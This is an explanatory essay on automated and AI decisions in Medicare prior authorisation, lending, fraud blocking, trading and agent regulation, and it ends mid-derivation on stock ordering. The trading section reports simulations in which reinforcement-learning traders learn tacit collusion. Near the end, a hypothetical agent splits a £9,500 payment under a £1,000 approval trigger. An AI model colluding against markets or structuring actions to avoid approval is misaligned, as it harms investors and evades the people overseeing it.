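WISeR covers services that CMS considers prone to overuse or fraud. These include skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Providers can request authorisation in advance or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before payment. Technology companies carry out the reviews with AI and clinical staff. When CMS announced the model in 2025, it said that licensed clinicians would make every final decision to refuse a request.

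The companies receive a percentage of what Medicare saves by not paying for care, according to National Law Review's *New WISeR Model Aims to Leverage AI Technology to Reduce Costs* (2025). If the share were 10%, a company would earn $2,000 by refusing a $20,000 implant and nothing by approving it. This gives the company a reason to set a low threshold for review and hurry its clinicians, unless the contract makes wrong refusals expensive.

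Total spending will be a poor measure of whether the model works. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* notes that a nationwide price change took effect on the same day, and that CMS estimates the change will cut Medicare's spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90% in 2026. A fair test would compare how many patients received each service in the six states and elsewhere, and have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals.

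### Approving alone but not denying alone

Insurers say they let programs approve care on their own but allow only clinicians to deny it. California made a version of this rule law in September 2024. SB 1120 bars AI, algorithms and other software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). A licensed physician or other health professional must make that decision, using the patient's own records. Because the law covers all software, it also applies to programs that use a fixed rule, like Cigna's.

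As introduced, the California Legislature's *CA SB1120* required a physician to supervise AI tools that inform approvals as well as denials. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an amendment removed a requirement that a clinician give final approval to every decision involving AI.

Treating approvals and denials differently makes sense because a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient without care she needs. The rule gives patients with straightforward requests a quick answer and leaves reviewers more time for cases where somebody could be denied coverage. But a wrong approval can also harm the patient. An unnecessary knee operation carries the risks of surgery, and if a program approves it alone, nobody at the insurer has a chance to question it.

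How well physician review protects patients depends on how carefully the physician checks the program's suggestions. An insurer can truthfully state that a physician made each decision even if the physician signs every denial the program suggests. Suppose 1,000 patients make valid requests and the program wrongly marks 100 of them for denial. A physician who reads those 100 files and judges nine in ten correctly will wrongly deny ten patients, while one who signs every suggested denial will wrongly deny all 100.

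Less obvious pressures can have a similar effect. A reviewer who opens the file may have a productivity target that leaves little time to disagree with the program, or may know that managers compare her decisions with its forecast. The Senate staff warn that reviewers may feel pressure to rubber-stamp a program's recommendations even if the program can approve requests but not deny them, and recommend stronger federal rules against such influence. State laws may offer little help to people on Medicare Advantage, since federal law overrode most of the state-law claims in the nH Predict case.

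California requires insurers to use the patient's own records, so a doctor may not sign a denial without opening them. Regulators can't tell from the denial letter whether a doctor has complied. An insurer's logs can show whether the doctor opened the records, for how long, and how often she rejected the program's suggestion. Regulators could also insert some valid requests marked for denial and count how many the doctors approve.

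## Lending decisions

Lending programs are hard to test because nobody finds out whether refused applicants would have repaid, even though lenders keep detailed records of the loans they made. For the same reason, a refused borrower can almost never show that the lender was wrong, while a patient can sometimes show on appeal that her insurer was.

### From request to funding

A woman who wants to borrow £8,000 enters her income, her job and the purpose of the loan on the lender's website. The lender's software then fetches her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and repayments. Turner Lee (2025), in *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that an applicant's type of device, her email provider and whether she capitalises her name can also help predict how she handles money.

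A learned model then predicts her risk of default, here 7%, and the lender uses the forecast to set a price. Take a one-year loan that she repays in one payment. Suppose the money costs the lender 5%, and that it recovers 40% of the sum lent from each defaulter. If p is the probability of default, the lender breaks even at the interest rate r for which

(1 − p)(1 + r) + 0.4p = 1.05.

The break-even interest rate, r, is 9.9% at a 7% risk of default and 16.5% at a 15% risk. The lender adds a margin for profit, so it can often offer a riskier applicant a more expensive loan instead of refusing. However, a higher rate drives away applicants who have better offers elsewhere, and the larger repayment makes those who stay more likely to default. A forecast of default risk that ignores the interest rate can therefore be too low.

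The program approves, refuses or escalates the application according to the lender's cut-offs. If it approves and the applicant accepts, the software checks her identity and income, then pays out the money. In the EU, under the SCHUFA ruling, the score itself can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

### What Upstart's 91% counts

Upstart is an American company whose programs assess borrowers for banks and investors that fund the loans. According to Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), 91% of its loans were fully automated in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 92% a year earlier. With its results for the following quarter, Upstart (2026) put the share at "more than 90%".

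A loan counts as fully automated if Upstart's staff did not have to do anything. For personal loans, this applies to every step from the first rate request to the release of the money. For car loans and credit lines secured on a home, it applies only to the steps up to approval, because local rules and outside parties require a person to act before the money is released.

The 91% figure is a share of the loans that Upstart's programs arranged, so it leaves out refusals. In the same quarter, only 19.7% of requests for a rate led to a loan. Out of 100 requests, about 18 therefore became loans without any work by Upstart's staff, and about two became loans with some. The other 80 ended without a loan because the applicant didn't qualify or didn't take the offer, and the 91% figure doesn't show whether a person looked at any of them.

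Upstart uses separate models to verify income and identity, detect fraud and spot loan stacking, in which a borrower takes out several loans before any of them appears on their credit file. Staff probably handle cases where these checks fail or conflict. An ordinary application can also need a person if one of the steps is still manual.

### Machine against underwriter

The best comparison of programs and people in lending comes from an American finance company that buys car loans from dealers. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) analyzes an experiment the company ran itself. Starting at the end of 2012, the company randomly assigned each application, with equal probability, to an automated system or to one of its underwriters, the employees who decide on loans and set their terms. The system did the underwriter's whole job, including accepting or rejecting the application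 and bidding for the loan against other lenders. The dealer chose the best bid. The experiment produced about 140,000 loans, nearly all to people with poor credit.

The automated loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans and had a 6.8% lower default rate, both in relative terms. *Human vs. Machine* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020), an early draft of the study, puts the default rate of the underwriters' loans at 23.5%, so the automated loans had about 1.6 fewer defaults per 100.

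The underwriters and the system did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complicated loans, the underwriters' results got much worse, while the system's stayed fairly stable. This contradicts a common argument for human underwriting, that people are better at judging difficult borrowers.

Jansen and colleagues consider two explanations for the system's advantage. One is that a person can't weigh dozens of interacting facts at once. The other is that the underwriters earned a monthly commission, which gave them a reason to win loans with low interest rates. The system charged similar borrowers more. The company also restricted loans to high-risk borrowers when the amount exceeded 125% of the car's value. The underwriters' loans clustered at that limit, where the system's advantage was especially large. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from removing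 the commission, and the company could have tried to achieve that part by changing how it paid its staff.

Part of the extra profit also came from charging borrowers higher rates. The study shows that automation was better for the lender, but not whether it was better for applicants.

### The pandemic reversal

Lenders still differ widely in how much they automate, as Sarah Khoei points out in a study of US car loans. She attributes this to the protection underwriters give a lender when conditions change in ways the program's past data did not include.

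To test this, she compares loans on either side of credit-score cut-offs. Programs decide most loans just above a cut-off, and people decide more of those just below it. The borrowers are very similar, so a difference in how their loans perform may be due to who made the decision. In the stable years before the COVID-19 pandemic, the automated loans performed better, as in the experiment by Jansen and his co-authors. After the pandemic began, the loans that people had approved performed better.

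Nobody assigned these loans at random, so the evidence is weaker than the experiment's. The comparison is also valid only if the pandemic affected borrowers on both sides of a cut-off equally. If relief payments helped those just below it more, the underwriters would look better than they were. But the experiment's data end in July 2019, so they can't show how well its system would have performed during the pandemic.

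Upstart's loans have faced the same kind of risk. The company expects personal loans made between the second quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, and those made in the last quarter of 2024, to earn less than their target returns. It says its models do not predict some factors that affect repayment, such as the state of the economy. Its index of economic conditions was about 1.5 in June 2026, meaning that conditions were raising the risk on a personal loan by roughly 50%. An applicant with a 7% risk in normal times would then have a 10.5% risk, so the lender in the earlier example would send her to an officer instead of approving her automatically.

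A lender that has automated nearly all its decisions could keep sending a small random share of applications to underwriters. By comparing the underwriters' loans with the program's, the lender could see when the program had started to do worse than they did. The underwriters would also stay in practice.

### The missing outcomes

Jansen and his co-authors could not see the applications that either side refused, so they could not tell whether the system turned away more people who would have repaid. The two sides made about the same number of loans, so the system did not get its lower default rate by lending to far fewer people.

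A lending program learns from whether borrowers repaid, but the lender sees that outcome, called the label, only for the loans it made. Researchers call this problem selective labels. Suppose a program approves 800 of 1,000 applicants and refuses the other 200, whose predicted risk of default is 30%. The lender can't check that prediction because it made no loans to those 200 people.

| | Would repay | Would default | Can the lender see it? |
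|---|---|---|---|
| 800 approved | 752 | 48 | Yes |
| 200 refused, if the 30% forecast is right | 140 | 60 | No |
| 200 refused, if their true risk is 15% | 170 | 30 | No |

The lender's records are identical in both cases. With the costs used earlier (£1,000 for a default and £250 for losing a good customer), approving all 200 applicants would lose £25,000 if the forecast is right, but earn £12,500 if their true risk is 15%. In the second case, the lender would wrongly believe that its program had saved it money.

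The mistake can carry over to the next version of the program. If most of the 200 are self-employed, that version will learn from records with few self-employed borrowers and will have little evidence to correct the forecast. Past decisions can also make a group look safer than it is. If loan officers used to approve self-employed people only after reading their contracts, the records will show self-employed borrowers repaying well. A program that can't read contracts may then approve applicants the officers would have refused.

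### Random approvals and cheaper remedies

The direct remedy is to approve some refused applicants at random and see whether they repay. If the lender does this with 50 of the 200, it loses £6,250 on average if their risk is 30%, and earns £3,125 if it is 15%. Suppose eight of the 50 default. The 95% confidence interval for the group's default rate then runs from about 8% to 29%. This excludes the 30% forecast but includes rates on both sides of 20%, the threshold below which lending is profitable. If the observed rate stayed at 16%, the lender would need about 385 random approvals to show that the group's rate is below 20%. The group has only 200 applicants, so the lender would have to include later ones and then wait months or years for the loans to finish.

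Testing close to the threshold is cheaper, because a random approval costs the lender £25 on average at a predicted risk of 22%, compared with £125 at 30%. But this leaves the applicants with the highest predicted risk untested, and some of those predictions may be high because of a fault in the program. Random approvals can also harm borrowers, because those who default damage their credit records.

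Upstart keeps some loans on its own books for research, which includes testing its models on newer products. In June 2026, these made up 51% of the loans it held.

Other remedies use existing information, but each rests on an assumption that may be false. A lender can ask a credit bureau whether the people it refused later borrowed elsewhere and repaid. Those who got loans elsewhere are probably safer than those every lender refused, and they may have borrowed less or paid a different rate. The lender can also estimate the missing outcomes from approved borrowers with similar records, but this repeats any mistake the program makes about people who differ in ways the records don't show.

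Differences between loan officers can also help a lender estimate how often applicants rejected by a stricter officer would default. Suppose two officers each get 1,000 applications at random. The strict one approves 600, of whom 30 default, and the lenient one approves 800, of whom 62 default. If the lenient officer approves everybody the strict one would, then the extra 200 borrowers had 32 defaults, a rate of 16%. A lender loses this evidence if it replaces both officers with one program that applies the same rule to everybody.

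### Reasons for a refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant who is refused credit to know why. Regulation B, which implements the Act, normally requires the lender to notify her within 30 days of receiving her completed application. The lender must either give the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so saying that she failed to reach the lender's minimum score isn't enough.

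The duty applies whether a program or a person makes the decision. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance stating that lenders who use AI must give specific and accurate reasons, however complex their models are. Turner Lee told Congress in September 2025 that this guidance had since been revoked. The duty still stands because it comes from the Act, not the guidance.

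A program made of several hundred small corrections doesn't output reasons for its decisions, so the lender has to compute them. One common method, Shapley values, compares the applicant with a reference person and divides the difference in predicted risk among the inputs. Suppose a program uses only debts and time in the job. The table gives its forecasts on the log-odds scale, with probabilities in brackets.

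| | Low debts | High debts |
|---|---|---|
| Several years in the job | −2.2 (10%) | −1.6 (17%) |
| Under a year in the job | −1.8 (14%) | −0.6 (35%) |

The lender refuses an applicant with high debts and a new job, at 35%. The reference person has low debts and several years in the job, and the lender has to explain a difference of 1.6 between the two. High debts add 0.6 to the reference person's score, or 1.2 if the new job is already included. The average, 0.9, is the Shapley value for debts. The new job adds 0.4 on its own and 1.0 if high debts are already included, so its Shapley value is 0.7. The two values add up to 1.6, and the refusal letter lists debts first because their value is larger.

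The letter can mislead her even though every step is correct. If the lender had compared her with somebody who also had high debts, the new job would have accounted for the whole difference, and a letter about the same program and the same applicant would not have mentioned debts. The actual letter also ranks debts above the job, although a change in either one alone would have brought her below 25% and sent her to an officer.

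An input can also stand in for something else. A letter might give "short time at current address" as the reason, but the program may use that input mainly because people who move often tend to rent, or have recently arrived in the country. If several inputs carry the same information, the fitting procedure may rely on one of them almost by chance, and the letter then gives that one as the reason.

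The reasons in a refusal letter are not reliable advice. The Shapley values behind them describe how the program used an applicant's data, but don't predict what will happen if she changes her behaviour. For example, closing an old credit card to reduce the amount she could borrow may shorten her credit history and raise her predicted risk. The letters are most useful for finding wrong data. A woman refused for missed payments on a loan she never took out can recognise the mistake at once, while a reviewer who sees only her file may not.

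### Unequal errors and prices

A lending program can treat racial groups differently even if its data omits race, because applicants' names, addresses and other details partly reveal it. The program can also make more mistakes about people it has less information about. Turner Lee notes that Black and Hispanic people in the United States are more likely to have a limited credit history.

A short credit history can have a large effect. For example, a lender might refuse anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 12%, and receive applications from two groups of 1,000 people, each with a true default rate of 10%. Its program can separate safe applicants from risky ones fairly well in a group with long credit histories, but less sharply in a group with short ones.

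| | Long credit histories | Short credit histories |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800, at 4% risk | 600, at 7% risk |
| Refused | 200, at 34% risk | 400, at 14.5% risk |
| Refused people who would have repaid | 132 | 342 |
| Share of all reliable applicants refused | 15% | 38% |
| Break-even interest rate for those approved | 7.7% | 9.9% |

The forecasts are perfectly calibrated in both groups, and the groups are equally likely to repay. Even so, the lender refuses reliable people with short histories more than twice as often as those in the other group, and charges those it approves about £175 more on an £8,000 loan. Approved borrowers with short histories also default more often, so an auditor who looked only at defaults could conclude that the lender was generous to them. The result depends on the cut-off, since the lender would approve everybody with a short history if it refused only applicants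 whose forecast risk of default was above 20%.

More information about these applicants, such as their record of paying rent, could reduce the gap. But new data can also introduce new stand-ins for race.

Evidence from real lenders is mixed. A 2019 paper on US mortgages by Bartlett and co-authors found that online lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers more than other comparable borrowers, but by a smaller margin than traditional lenders did. Jansen and colleagues cite it in their draft as evidence that online lenders discriminate less. A loan officer's discretion can therefore harm minority borrowers more than a program's errors do.

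Programs can still harm many people. In July 2025, a student-loan company agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with the Massachusetts attorney general, partly over its AI underwriting. According to Turner Lee, the underwriting disproportionately penalised applicants who were not white or not citizens. A settlement is not a court's finding, and the amount doesn't show how many people the company wrongly refused.

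Such harm is hard to measure because lenders see repayment only on the loans they approve, a problem known as selective labels. An auditor can compare each group's refusal rate and the default rate among its approved borrowers, but can only estimate how many people were wrongly refused. US rules also generally bar lenders from asking applicants' race on consumer loans other than mortgages, so auditors often have to infer it from surnames and addresses.

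### Shares of firms, uses and loans

Upstart is unusual if the surveys are right, though they measure different things. In the Bank of England survey, 2% of AI uses were fully autonomous. In the same survey, 75% of firms used AI and another 10% planned to within three years (Sisodia, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*).

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers 352 financial firms, along with regulators and AI suppliers. Of the firms, 81% were adopting AI in some form, 54% were using or testing it to model credit risk, and 52% were using or testing AI agents (29% were running pilots and 23% had gone further). Many of these agents may do office work unrelated to lending. Fintechs (newer companies built around technology) make up more than half of the sample, and 57% of them are adopting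 agents, compared with 45% of traditional institutions. A sample with more banks would therefore show lower adoption of agents.

| Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| 2% fully autonomous | AI uses at UK financial firms in 2024 |
| 52% adopting AI agents | Financial firms in the Cambridge survey |
| 91% fully automated | Loans arranged through Upstart in one quarter of 2026 |

These figures are compatible. Suppose ten lenders each use AI for 50 tasks, and at each one only the lending program decides without a person. Then 2% of uses are fully autonomous, but all ten firms have one. If those programs decide nine in ten applications, 90% of lending decisions are also automatic. To find the real share, a survey would have to ask lenders how many applications they received, including those they refused, and how many a person decided.

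## Fraud blocking and trading

People can control fraud-blocking and trading programs only by setting limits in advance or checking afterwards, because the programs act too fast for anyone to review each decision first. A fraud-blocking program has to allow or block a card payment within a couple of seconds, and a trading program may have less than a thousandth of a second to take a price before a competitor does. A lender, by contrast, can wait a day for an officer to read an application.

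There are also too many payments for people to review. If each payment took one minute to read, a bank handling 10 million a day would need nearly 21,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

Banks automated these decisions with fixed rules before they used machine learning. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report to the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), therefore distinguishes automation from autonomy. When a learned model takes over a step that was already automatic, people have the same role as before. For example, a bank that replaces the rule "block foreign payments above £500" with a learned score gives up no human control, but it changes which customers' payments it blocks.

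### Scoring a payment

A woman pays £180 for shoes at an online shop that she has never used before.

1. The shop sends her card details and the amount to her bank through the card network.
2. The bank's software adds what it knows about her, such as her usual spending, the phone she uses and how many payments she has made in the past hour.
3. A learned model estimates the probability of fraud.
4. Fixed rules turn the estimate into an action. The bank can approve the payment, refuse it or ask for proof of identity, such as a passcode sent to her phone.
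5. The shop receives the answer.

The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial regulators. Its June 2026 draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reports that banks and payment companies of various sizes widely use machine learning to screen payments.

Fraud is rare, so most of the people that even an accurate program blocks are honest. Suppose that 0.1% of a bank's 10 million payments are fraudulent, and that its program blocks 80% of those and 0.5% of the honest ones. It would block 8,000 fraudulent payments and 49,950 honest ones.

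| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program blocks the payment | 8,000 | 49,950 | 57,950 |
| Program allows the payment | 2,000 | 9,940,050 | 9,942,050 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only about 14% of the blocked payments are fraudulent. To raise that to half while still catching the same share of fraud, the program could block no more than 0.08% of honest payments.

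The bank may still be right to use the program. If each wrong block costs it £20 in calls and lost goodwill, the 49,950 wrong blocks cost about £1 million, or £125 for every fraud stopped. That is worth paying if the average fraud costs the bank more than £125. The calculation leaves out customers' losses, which could be large for someone trying to pay for a hotel room late at night.

Asking the customer for a passcode is often better than refusing the payment. If the bank sends a passcode for all 57,950 flagged payments, and 90% of honest customers enter it but only 10% of thieves can, the bank stops 7,200 frauds and 4,995 honest payments. About 59% of the payments it stops are fraudulent. The customer in effect reviews her own payment, which takes her a few seconds and costs the bank almost nothing.

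Asking for a passcode works against a thief who has stolen a card number, but it fails when a criminal has persuaded the customer to send the money herself, because she will enter the passcode. Since October 2024, UK banks have generally had to refund victims of such scams up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Suppose blocking an honest customer's transfer costs the sending bank £20. If a £1,000 scam used to cost the bank only £20 in complaint handling, it had reason to block transfers with a fraud probability above 50%. Now that it also pays half of the refund, that threshold falls to below 4%. The change protects victims better, but it also leads banks to stop more honest customers' transfers.

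### Frozen accounts

A customer can usually get a blocked card payment through within minutes by confirming that she made it and trying again. Transfers can take longer. UK banks may hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

A customer whose account is frozen may be unable to pay her rent or receive her wages. If a UK bank suspects that money comes from crime, it has to report this to the National Crime Agency and may need the agency's consent before it releases the money. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal can keep the money frozen for another 31 days, or longer if a court agrees. The bank may commit an offence if it tells the customer about the report, so she may not learn why she can't use her account.

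A customer whose money has been blocked can send the bank evidence of where it came from, such as payslips or a contract for the sale of a car. If the bank still refuses to release the money, she can make a formal complaint and then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for customers. The ombudsman can order compensation, but probably too late to help with that month's rent.

Some methods of finding criminals' accounts will also flag innocent customers. The FSB draft describes a digital bank that compares the backgrounds of customers' identity photographs to find mule accounts, which criminals use to move stolen money. Matching backgrounds may mean that one gang opened ten accounts in the same room, or that three students share a flat.

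The need for speed justifies blocking a payment automatically, but not leaving an account frozen for weeks without human review. If 1% of the 57,950 daily blocks led to a frozen account, the bank would have about 580 cases a day. At half an hour each, about 36 people could review them all. Mills expects firms to keep human approval, review or escalation for disputed payments and possible fraud, even as they automate routine work.

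### Approving the rule instead of the payment

People can also approve the rules that a program uses to block payments. One large bank described in the FSB draft uses an AI agent that looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules to stop them. The bank's fraud analysts review every rule before it takes effect. The agent helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year from a year earlier.

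The fall in losses is weak evidence that the agent works. There is no estimate of what losses would have been without it. The case study also doesn't report how many legitimate payments the new rules blocked, which matters because a bank could cut its fraud losses by 20% just by blocking more people.

The division of work is still sensible, because an analyst can spend an hour on a rule that will decide thousands of payments. She can test it on last month's payments first. If it would have blocked 400, of which 60 were fraudulent, she can decide whether that is good enough. But if she approves a rule by mistake, the error affects thousands of payments instead of one customer's payment.

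### Where trading programs learn

In trading, learned models mainly do three jobs.

**Forecasting.** A program predicts whether a price will rise or fall over the next second, day or month, using past prices, company reports or news. If the price moves by 1p each time and the forecast is right 51% of the time, the trader gains an average of 0.02p per share before costs. A trading cost of 0.03p per share would turn that into a loss.

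**Order execution.** If a pension fund sells a million shares all at once, it will push the price down, but if it sells slowly, the price may fall for other reasons before it finishes. A reinforcement-learning program can use the prices that earlier orders achieved to learn how to divide such large orders. A person has already decided to sell, and the program only chooses when and in what amounts.

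A market maker offers to buy and sell the same share at slightly different prices and earns the difference. It risks losing money when it trades with somebody who knows more. Suppose one customer in ten knows that the price is about to move by 30p. If the market maker sets its prices a distance s from the current price, it earns s from each of the other nine customers and loses 30 − s to the informed one. It breaks even when 9s = 30 − s, or s = 3p. A learned model can estimate how likely the next customer is to be informed, and the program then adjusts its prices.

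Machine learning doesn't always improve on older methods. The FSB draft describes a large bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business and found that it did not consistently beat the existing model. The training data also did not represent the conditions in which the bank would use the new model, so the bank postponed it and kept the old one.

The FSB draft finds little evidence that firms use generative AI for fully autonomous trading. Some firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare instructions for execution.

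### Learning not to compete

Competing traders can profit if they all agree to trade less aggressively, but such an agreement is illegal. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) shows that learning programs can reach the same result without an agreement, much as pricing programs have in simulated shops.

In one simulated market, a few traders are reinforcement-learning programs that are given the value of a share. Other traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders. Each program keeps a running estimate of the long-term profit from every order size. It usually picks the size with the highest estimate but sometimes experiments with others. The programs can't send each other messages, but they have access to past prices.

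An invented example shows the possible gain. Two programs have information that a share priced at £10.00 is worth £11.20, and every 100 shares they buy raise the price by 1p.

| | Shares each buys | Price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | £10.80 | £1,600 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | £10.60 | £1,800 |
| One holds back and the other doesn't | 3,000 and 4,500 | £10.75 | £1,350 and £2,025 |

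A program that trades aggressively while the other holds back earns an extra £225 once. If the other program detects the higher price and responds by trading aggressively too, both then earn £200 less in every round than they did by holding back, so two such rounds wipe out the first program's gain. Dou and his co-authors find that their programs learn such a strategy when prices are not too noisy. The programs hold back until an unusual price suggests that one of them has traded more aggressively, and then they all trade aggressively for a while.

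In noisier markets the programs can't detect this, but they still make higher profits than they would under competition because of a flaw in how they learn. If a program tries a large order and has bad luck, it gives that order size a low estimate and stops trying it, so it never learns that the size was a good choice. If it has good luck, it keeps placing large orders until further results correct its estimate. All the programs have this flaw, so they all trade too cautiously.

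Other investors lose in both cases. In the example, the price moves two-thirds of the way to the share's true value when the programs compete, but only halfway when they hold back, which leaves people who rely on the price with worse information.

There is good reason to doubt that real markets work this way. These programs typically need a huge number of rounds to learn, in a market whose rules stay the same. A real firm would lose money while its program experimented, and conditions would change before it finished learning. Real markets also have more competitors. With ten traders in the example, one who stopped holding back would earn £729 and each round of punishment would cost about £241, so the punishment would have to last more than three rounds, instead of just over one, to outweigh that gain. A new trader who had never learned to hold back could also take the profit.

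The learning flaw is easier to avoid, because a firm with a better program would discover that larger orders are profitable. It would matter more if many firms bought similar programs from the same few suppliers. Mills also warns that such dependence could make firms behave alike. The simulations show that traders can collude without communicating, but not that any real traders do. Proving it would be difficult, because an investigator would have to know what information each program had about the share's value when it traded.

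### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-known failure of automated trading happened at Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares. Its software followed rules that people had written, so the failure involved no machine learning. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in an order of October 2013.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the market, but a technician missed one of them. The new code reused a marker that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the marker started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

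Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when they added up to the full amount. It didn't stop because Knight had moved the counting code in 2005 without retesting Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second.

People had chances to prevent the losses. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When staff then looked for the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers as well.

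Knight lost more than $460 million. It needed a rescue by outside investors within days, and merged with another trading firm the following year.

### Limits and kill switches

The US Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders automatically before they reach the market. The checks must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates or have an implausible price or size. The SEC brought its first case under this rule against Knight, which paid $12 million to settle it.

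Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but no automatic control enforced it. The account's positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so automatic enforcement would have stopped the trading in roughly one second.

| Control | What it does | Likely effect at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each order | Rejects an order that is too large or badly priced | Little, because the average trade was about 100 shares |
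| Limit on total positions | Rejects orders that would take the total above a cap | Trading stops after about a second |
| Kill switch | Cancels waiting orders and blocks new ones | Trading stops when somebody presses it |

A kill switch doesn't undo completed trades. When Knight stopped its program, it owned about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it hadn't meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it didn't own and would have to buy back. If all those prices had then moved 1% against it, Knight would have lost another $66.5 million. Closing the positions quickly would also have moved prices against it.

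Stopping a program that is working correctly can create the same problem. For example, a program might buy £1 million of one bank's shares and sell £1 million of another's to protect the firm against a general fall in bank shares. If somebody stops it between the two trades, the firm is left with an unintended £1 million bet on one bank's shares.

Firms can reduce this risk with a mode that allows only trades that shrink existing positions. This mode needs an accurate record of those positions, which should come from a separate system because the program itself may be counting them wrong. The FSB draft similarly describes kill switches that range from a complete shutdown, as in algorithmic trading, to a gradual handover to people.

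If a bank switches off its fraud program and lets every payment through, all 10,000 frauds a day in the earlier example succeed. If it refuses every payment instead, millions of customers can't buy anything. The bank therefore needs a simpler set of rules to fall back on, and has to test them in advance.

### What regulators say about AI agents

The Mills review adapts the five user roles of Feng and colleagues, which range from operator to observer, and expects firms to choose among them according to risk. It does not recommend a general rule that a person must approve an AI agent's actions. Routine actions that are easy to reverse can be automatic, while actions that are expensive or matter a great deal to a customer need stronger controls. A person might approve an action in advance, supervise while the agent works, or review only the exceptions.

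According to the review, human approval may also be a weak check, because reviewers may have too many cases, lack the right information or accept the program's output too readily. Mills doubts that full autonomy would fit current UK regulation or public opinion.

The review covers trading less because, according to JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services*, wholesale markets were outside its scope. The FCA decides which of the review's recommendations to adopt. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the regime that makes senior managers personally accountable will not change, and the FCA should publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026.

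The FSB's guidance covers all financial firms but doesn't bind them. Its June draft suggests that a person should approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, and gives a health insurance claim as an example. For agents that move money, it suggests these controls:

- a person, or two people, must approve payments above a certain value
- the agent prepares a payment but a person carries it out
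- the firm keeps a record of everything the agent does
- the firm investigates reviewers who always agree with the agent.

The final version came out on 15 October 2026 and is stricter about agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warns instead that they may interpret goals in unexpected ways. An agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, according to passages quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Firms may therefore have to revise their triggers after such changes.

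Case-by-case approval can't work for ordinary card payments or exchange orders. At Knight's rate of trading, a firm that allowed five seconds per trade would have needed more than 7,000 people approving trades at once, and prices would have changed before they finished. Individual approval can work for large, infrequent payments. If one in 10,000 of the bank's payments is above £50,000, 21 people could spend ten minutes on each of the 1,000 such payments a day.

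An approval trigger based only on the size of each payment can miss a large total. An agent that needs approval for any payment above £1,000 could send £9,500 in ten payments of £950 without asking anyone, perhaps only because it had received ten separate invoices. A second limit on the daily total would catch this.

These controls work inside one firm, but agents at different firms may react to the same news. Suchitra Nair of the consultancy Deloitte warns in CeFPro Connect's *Banks Face New Risks as Agentic AI Powers Toward 2026 Launch* (2025) that this could speed up bank runs. If 200,000 customers had agents that moved their £5,000 savings whenever another bank looked safer or paid more, £1 billion could leave a bank in an afternoon. Each transfer would be small, reversible and within the customer's limits, so none would trigger a request for approval.

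FinRegLab's *The Next Wave Arrives* adds sudden market crashes to this list of risks and suggests that regulators may need monitoring tools that match the speed of agents. Mills wants the FCA to have AI tools that can find patterns across firms. Stock exchanges, unlike savings accounts, already have a way to pause activity across firms. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day before 3:25 p.m., which gives people time to read the news and decide what to do.

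## Ordering stock and setting prices

Some retailers let programs order stock and set prices without anyone's approval, because a large retailer makes millions of these decisions and individual mistakes usually do less harm than in lending or medicine. A shop that orders too many shirts can sell them at a discount, and it can correct a bad price the next morning. Retailers can also follow their planners' corrections to the programs' decisions in some shops and ignore them in others, which gives unusually good evidence about whether the corrections help.

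### The stock rule

A shop manager has to order stock before she knows the demand. Suppose the shop buys an item for £4, sells it for £10 and clears any leftovers at £1. Each unit of unmet demand costs the shop £6 in lost profit (Cu), and each leftover unit costs it £3 (Co).

If she has already decided on q units, she can ask whether one more is worth buying. It earns Cu if demand is higher than q and loses Co otherwise. If F(q) is the probability that demand is q or less, she should add the unit as long as

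(1 − F(q)) × Cu > F(q) × Co, which rearranges to F(q) < Cu / (Cu + Co).

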